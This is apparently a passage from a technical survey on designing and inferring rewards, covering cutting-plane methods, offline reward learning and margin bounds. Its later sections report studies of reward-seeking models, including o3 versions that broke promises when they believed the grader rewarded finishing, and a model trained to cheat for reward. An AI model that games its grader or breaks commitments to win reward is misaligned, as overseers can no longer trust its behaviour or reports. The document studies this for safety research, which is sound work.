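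A designer who knows roughly how the environment might change can test a reward before using it:

1. List the possible changes, and write down the desired behaviour for each. If almost no attempt to leave state 1 succeeds, for example, staying there may be better.
2. Solve the forward problem for each change and record the margins. Then vary the change until a margin reaches zero, as it does at a success rate of 50% for the plain reward and 86% for the shaped one.
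3. Check how much depends on the choice of reward. For each state and each unwanted action, use a linear programme to find the bounded reward that induces the target in the original environment but most favours the unwanted action in the new one. If no such reward favours any unwanted action, every compatible reward passes, apart from ties.
4. If the designed reward fails, add the conditions for the new environment, with a margin, and solve the design problem again.
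5. Test the result in environments that played no part in the design.

Suppose the designer of the shaped reward wants the agent to leave state 1 at any success rate from 50% to 100%. In this example, both optimality conditions are linear in the success rate, so the designer only needs to check the two ends of the range. The smallest total change lowers the reward for staying in state 1 from 1 to about −0.67, before adding a margin. In larger problems, where several transition probabilities change together, the designer should also test points in between.

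If the reward came from demonstrations by entropy-regularized experts, the designer can replace step 3 with the rank test of Rolland and colleagues. If step 4 has no solution, the designer can change the targets or let the reward depend on which environment the agent is in.

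## Large problems, unknown dynamics and trained models

The exact conditions for an MDP include one equation or inequality for each state-action pair, and the designer needs the transition probabilities to write them down. A robot arm with six joints, each in one of 100 positions, has 10¹² states, so nobody can tabulate where every action leads from every state. Chan and colleagues note that the exact programme is typically too difficult for practical problems of this size, where the designer often has recordings of behaviour instead of a complete policy.

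Designers usually begin by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features,

r(s, a) = Σ θₖfₖ(s, a),

so the unknowns are perhaps ten weights θₖ instead of trillions of separate rewards. A policy's long-run reward is then the same weighted sum of its discounted feature totals, which the designer can estimate by averaging over recordings. This reduces the number of unknowns but not the number of conditions, so the designer also needs a way to ignore most of the conditions.

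### Adding only the conditions that fail

Chan and colleagues describe a method that alternates between the agent's problem and the designer's:

1. Guess the weights.
2. Find the agent's best policy under those weights, and store it.
3. Choose new weights under which the target behaviour beats every stored policy by as much as possible.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the agent's best policy is no better than the target.

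Each stored policy adds one inequality, which cuts away the weights under which that policy scores higher than the target. Methods that do this are called cutting-plane methods.

In the two-state example, suppose the reward is w₁ for each step in state 1, w₂ for each step in state 2, and m for each move. All three weights must lie between −1 and 1. The agent starts in state 1, and the table gives the discounted totals for three policies.

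| Policy | Steps in state 1 | Steps in state 2 | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target (move, then stay) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay in state 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Go back and forth | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |

The designer first guesses w₁ = 1 and sets the other weights to 0. The agent stays in state 1 and earns 2, while the target policy would earn 1. This adds the inequality

w₁ + w₂ + m ≥ 2w₁.

The weights that satisfy it by the widest margin are (−1, 1, 1), which give the target 1 and staying −2, and finding them completes one round.

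In the next round, the agent goes back and forth to collect the reward for moving repeatedly, and earns 1.33. Once the designer stores this policy too, the best weights are (−1, 1, −0.67), and the target earns 1.33 more than either rival. When the designer solves the agent's problem again, no policy does better than the target, so the method stops.

Any policy that beats the target provides a valid inequality, even if it is far from the agent's best. Stopping is harder to justify, because it requires proof that no policy beats the target. If the designer uses reinforcement learning for step 2 and it fails to find the best policy, the method can stop at a reward under which an undiscovered policy still beats the target.

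### Whole-number decisions

Wang's algorithm uses cutting planes for decisions that must be whole numbers. Suppose the farmer in the feed problem can buy only whole sacks, and the animals now need 5 units of protein and 8 of energy. Grain costs 2 a sack and beans cost 6. The official wants to get the farmer to buy 2 sacks of each while changing the prices by the smallest total amount.

The algorithm first solves the farmer's problem at the current prices. The target order costs 16, but 5 sacks of grain cost only 10. This gives the inequality 2c₁ + 2c₂ ≤ 5c₁, where c₁ is the price of grain and c₂ the price of beans. The smallest change that satisfies it is to raise the price of grain to 4. The target then costs 20, but 3 sacks of grain and 1 of beans cost 18, which gives the inequality c₂ ≤ c₁. A price of 6 for both feeds satisfies both inequalities, and solving the farmer's problem a third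 time confirms that no order is cheaper than the target.

The official cannot avoid this work by assuming that the farmer can buy part of a sack. Under that assumption, the target is optimal only if grain costs exactly three times as much as beans, whereas with whole sacks it is optimal if grain costs from one to three times as much. Bodur, Chan and Zhu show in *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization* that ignoring whole-number requirements can make the answer arbitrarily bad.

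They also found a way to use fewer inequalities. The inequality from an alternative depends only on the alternative's direction from the target, not its distance. An order of 1 sack of grain and 5 of beans lies on the straight line between the target and an order of 8 sacks of beans, so both orders rule out the same prices. Two nearby alternatives, (3, 1) and (1, 5), give every inequality the official needs, so the order of 5 sacks of grain that Wang's algorithm found first was unnecessary.

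Bodur and colleagues therefore search a small "trust region" around the target first. If the official considers only orders that differ from the target by at most two sacks in total, the first search finds (3, 1). When a region contains nothing better than the target, the algorithm enlarges or removes it. The algorithm always searches the full set of decisions before it stops, so the final answer is still exact. Ending a search after five seconds if it has already found a decision that beats the target improves the method further.

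They tested these methods on 219 problems with between 34 and 11,700 variables, built from a standard benchmark library. With an hour for each problem, Wang's algorithm solved 66 and the best new version solved 136. The new version needed only 90 seconds per problem to match Wang's total. None of the methods solved the other 83, often because the forward problem became much slower to solve as the region grew. The time needed to solve the forward problem therefore limits the size of inverse problem that these methods can solve exactly.

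### Working from recordings alone

In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations and Feedback*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) consider a designer who does not know the transition probabilities and cannot experiment, but has N recordings of a demonstrator, each H steps long. The designer uses these to estimate the demonstrator's occupancy measure d(s, a), scaled to sum to 1, and d(s, a, s′), the part of d(s, a) that leads to state s′.

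To use these estimates, one multiplies each Bellman inequality by d(s, a):

d(s, a)v(s) − γ Σ d(s, a, s′)v(s′) ≥ d(s, a)r(s, a).

The unknown transition probability appears only as part of d(s, a, s′), which the designer can estimate by counting transitions. Because these counts contain sampling errors, Kim and colleagues relax the balance equations for the occupancies and let the demonstrator fall short of the optimum by a small amount ε₀. The remaining conditions are linear, so the designer can still search the estimated compatible set with a linear programme.

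This set always contains the zero reward. Kim and colleagues avoid it by choosing the reward that maximizes the gap between the demonstrator and an agent that acts at random. This requires only a few recordings of random behaviour.

The guarantee covers policies that visit each state-action pair at most B times as often as the demonstrator does. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and totals are multiplied by 1 − γ, then with probability at least 1 − 3δ, no such policy beats the demonstrator by more than

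ε₀ + (1 + B)γᴴ + (1 − γᴴ)[√(2 log(1/δ)/N) + B√(2|S||A| log(2/δ)/N)],

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The second term comes from cutting the recordings off after H steps, and the terms with N from having a limited number of them.

For this worst-case bound to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 97% confidence, it needs about 575,000 demonstrations, even with only 10 states, 2 actions, B = 5 and very long recordings. Short recordings can make the bound useless. If γ = 0.95 and each recording has 20 steps, the second term alone is about 2.15, but no two totals can differ by more than 2.

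A more basic limitation is that the recordings contain no information about actions the demonstrator never takes. In the two-state example, a demonstrator who follows the target policy never stays in state 1, so the inequality for that action becomes 0 ≥ 0. A reward of −1 for both target actions and 0 for the others satisfies all the estimated conditions, but an agent would avoid the losses by staying in state 1 forever. Comparing the demonstrator with a random agent would steer the designer away from this reward, but the estimated conditions do not exclude it. The designer needs recordings that include the wrong actions, or another source of information about them.

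People's judgements can provide some of that information. If someone prefers one recording to another, Kim and colleagues require the preferred one to have at least as high a total reward, within a tolerance that allows for conflicting answers. Each comparison adds one linear inequality. Unlike the usual maximum-likelihood methods, this approach does not assume a particular formula for how often people choose the worse recording.

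The experiments used random MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions, one always worth 1.0 and the other 0.9. Each recording lasted 20 steps, and the experiment was repeated 200 times for each sample size. The linear programmes generally recovered the right behaviour more accurately than a maximum-likelihood method, and adding comparisons improved them further. Graded comparisons helped more than simple choices. In a separate test with comparisons alone, the linear programme's error also fell faster than the maximum-likelihood method's. But that test favoured the linear programme, because the simulated person always chose the better recording, contrary to the maximum-likelihood method's assumptions.

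According to Kim and colleagues, most earlier methods with error bounds for the compatible set needed a simulator or the freedom to explore. A method from about the same time also works from recordings alone, but its estimated set is not convex, which makes choosing a reward from it harder. Several practical imitation algorithms, including ValueDICE and IQ-Learn, use the duality between values and occupancies, but they have no proven limit on how much data they need. Kim and colleagues' guarantee also holds for rewards built from features if the chosen family contains a reward that meets the conditions. They leave neural networks, which make the problem non-convex, to future work.

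### When training stops short of the optimum

All these methods give guarantees about an agent that optimises the reward, but training may stop at a good policy that is not optimal.

A margin still provides useful information in this case. Suppose the target action beats every other action by at least m in long-run value. Each wrong action then costs the agent at least m, so

discounted number of wrong actions ≤ shortfall/m,

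where the shortfall is the target policy's total minus the agent's. Under the rewards (1, 0, 3, 0), the target earns 3 from state 1 and the smallest margin is 0.5. If a trained agent earns 2.9 on average, it takes at most 0.2 discounted wrong actions per run.

The designer can check this bound without knowing how the agent was trained or what its goal is. In a large problem, the target's total reward may be unknown, but any state values that satisfy the Bellman inequalities give an upper limit on it. The bound applies only in the environment where the designer measured the agent's reward. It also counts all mistakes equally, so it can hide a rare but disastrous action.

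### When the agent learns a different aim

A trained agent can also earn the maximum reward while pursuing an aim the designer did not intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. A more capable model may learn to satisfy its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. The paper calls a model a reward-seeker to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

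A reward-seeking model seems to be exactly the optimiser that inverse optimization assumes. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, this model acts just like one that pursues its developers' goals. The two are indistinguishable in training, so a correct reward does not rule out reward-seeking. They can behave differently when the grader is absent or makes mistakes.

Højmark and colleagues separate the two aims by changing what a model believes. They train two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other the preferences are reversed. Both copies then face a task that they can finish only by breaking a promise. The researchers use training rather than stating the grader's preference in the prompt because the model might disbelieve the prompt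 or recognise that it is being tested.

They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Across 14 coding tests, the model also sided with the grader more as training went on, while its preferences between other authorities changed little. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat for reward raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

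This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but the result may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so the two studies do not show which part of the training produces reward-seeking.

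*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies how training spreads traits that nobody chose to reward. In its experiments, the reward depended only on the quality of a model's actions, but some actions also had an unrelated trait. When the trait tended to accompany high quality, training made it more common. The Price equation, which biologists use to relate a trait's spread to its correlation with reproductive success, tracked these changes closely. A trait that was absent at the start could not spread, even if it would have accompanied high reward. The result of training therefore depends on what the model already does, as well as on the reward.

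*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. Training variety may be one such pressure. In the toy model from *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and enough variety can make it dominant even if it is very unlikely at first.

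If real training works the same way, this complicates the advice to design a reward for several environments at once, because training in all of them may favour an agent that looks for whatever each grader rewards. The designer can still use many environments to choose the reward, but training in them may not give the agent the intended aim.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in over 100 different sequences of tasks and found that salient features of the environment also strongly influenced how the agents behaved in over 250 unfamiliar environments. A designer who wants an agent to pursue a coin should therefore vary the coin's position and colour in tests, even if the reward is correct.

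The table separates the claims that a designer can prove about a reward from those that require evidence about the trained agent.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The target policy is optimal under the reward | A certificate, if the transition probabilities are right |
| The demonstrator is nearly optimal under an estimated reward | Enough long recordings, but only in comparison with behaviour they cover |
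| The agent seldom departs from the target where it trained | The agent's measured reward, together with the margin |
| The agent will behave well in a new environment | Tests there, since the conditions predict only what an optimiser would do |
| The agent has the intended aim | Experiments in which the intended aim and its rivals lead to different behaviour |
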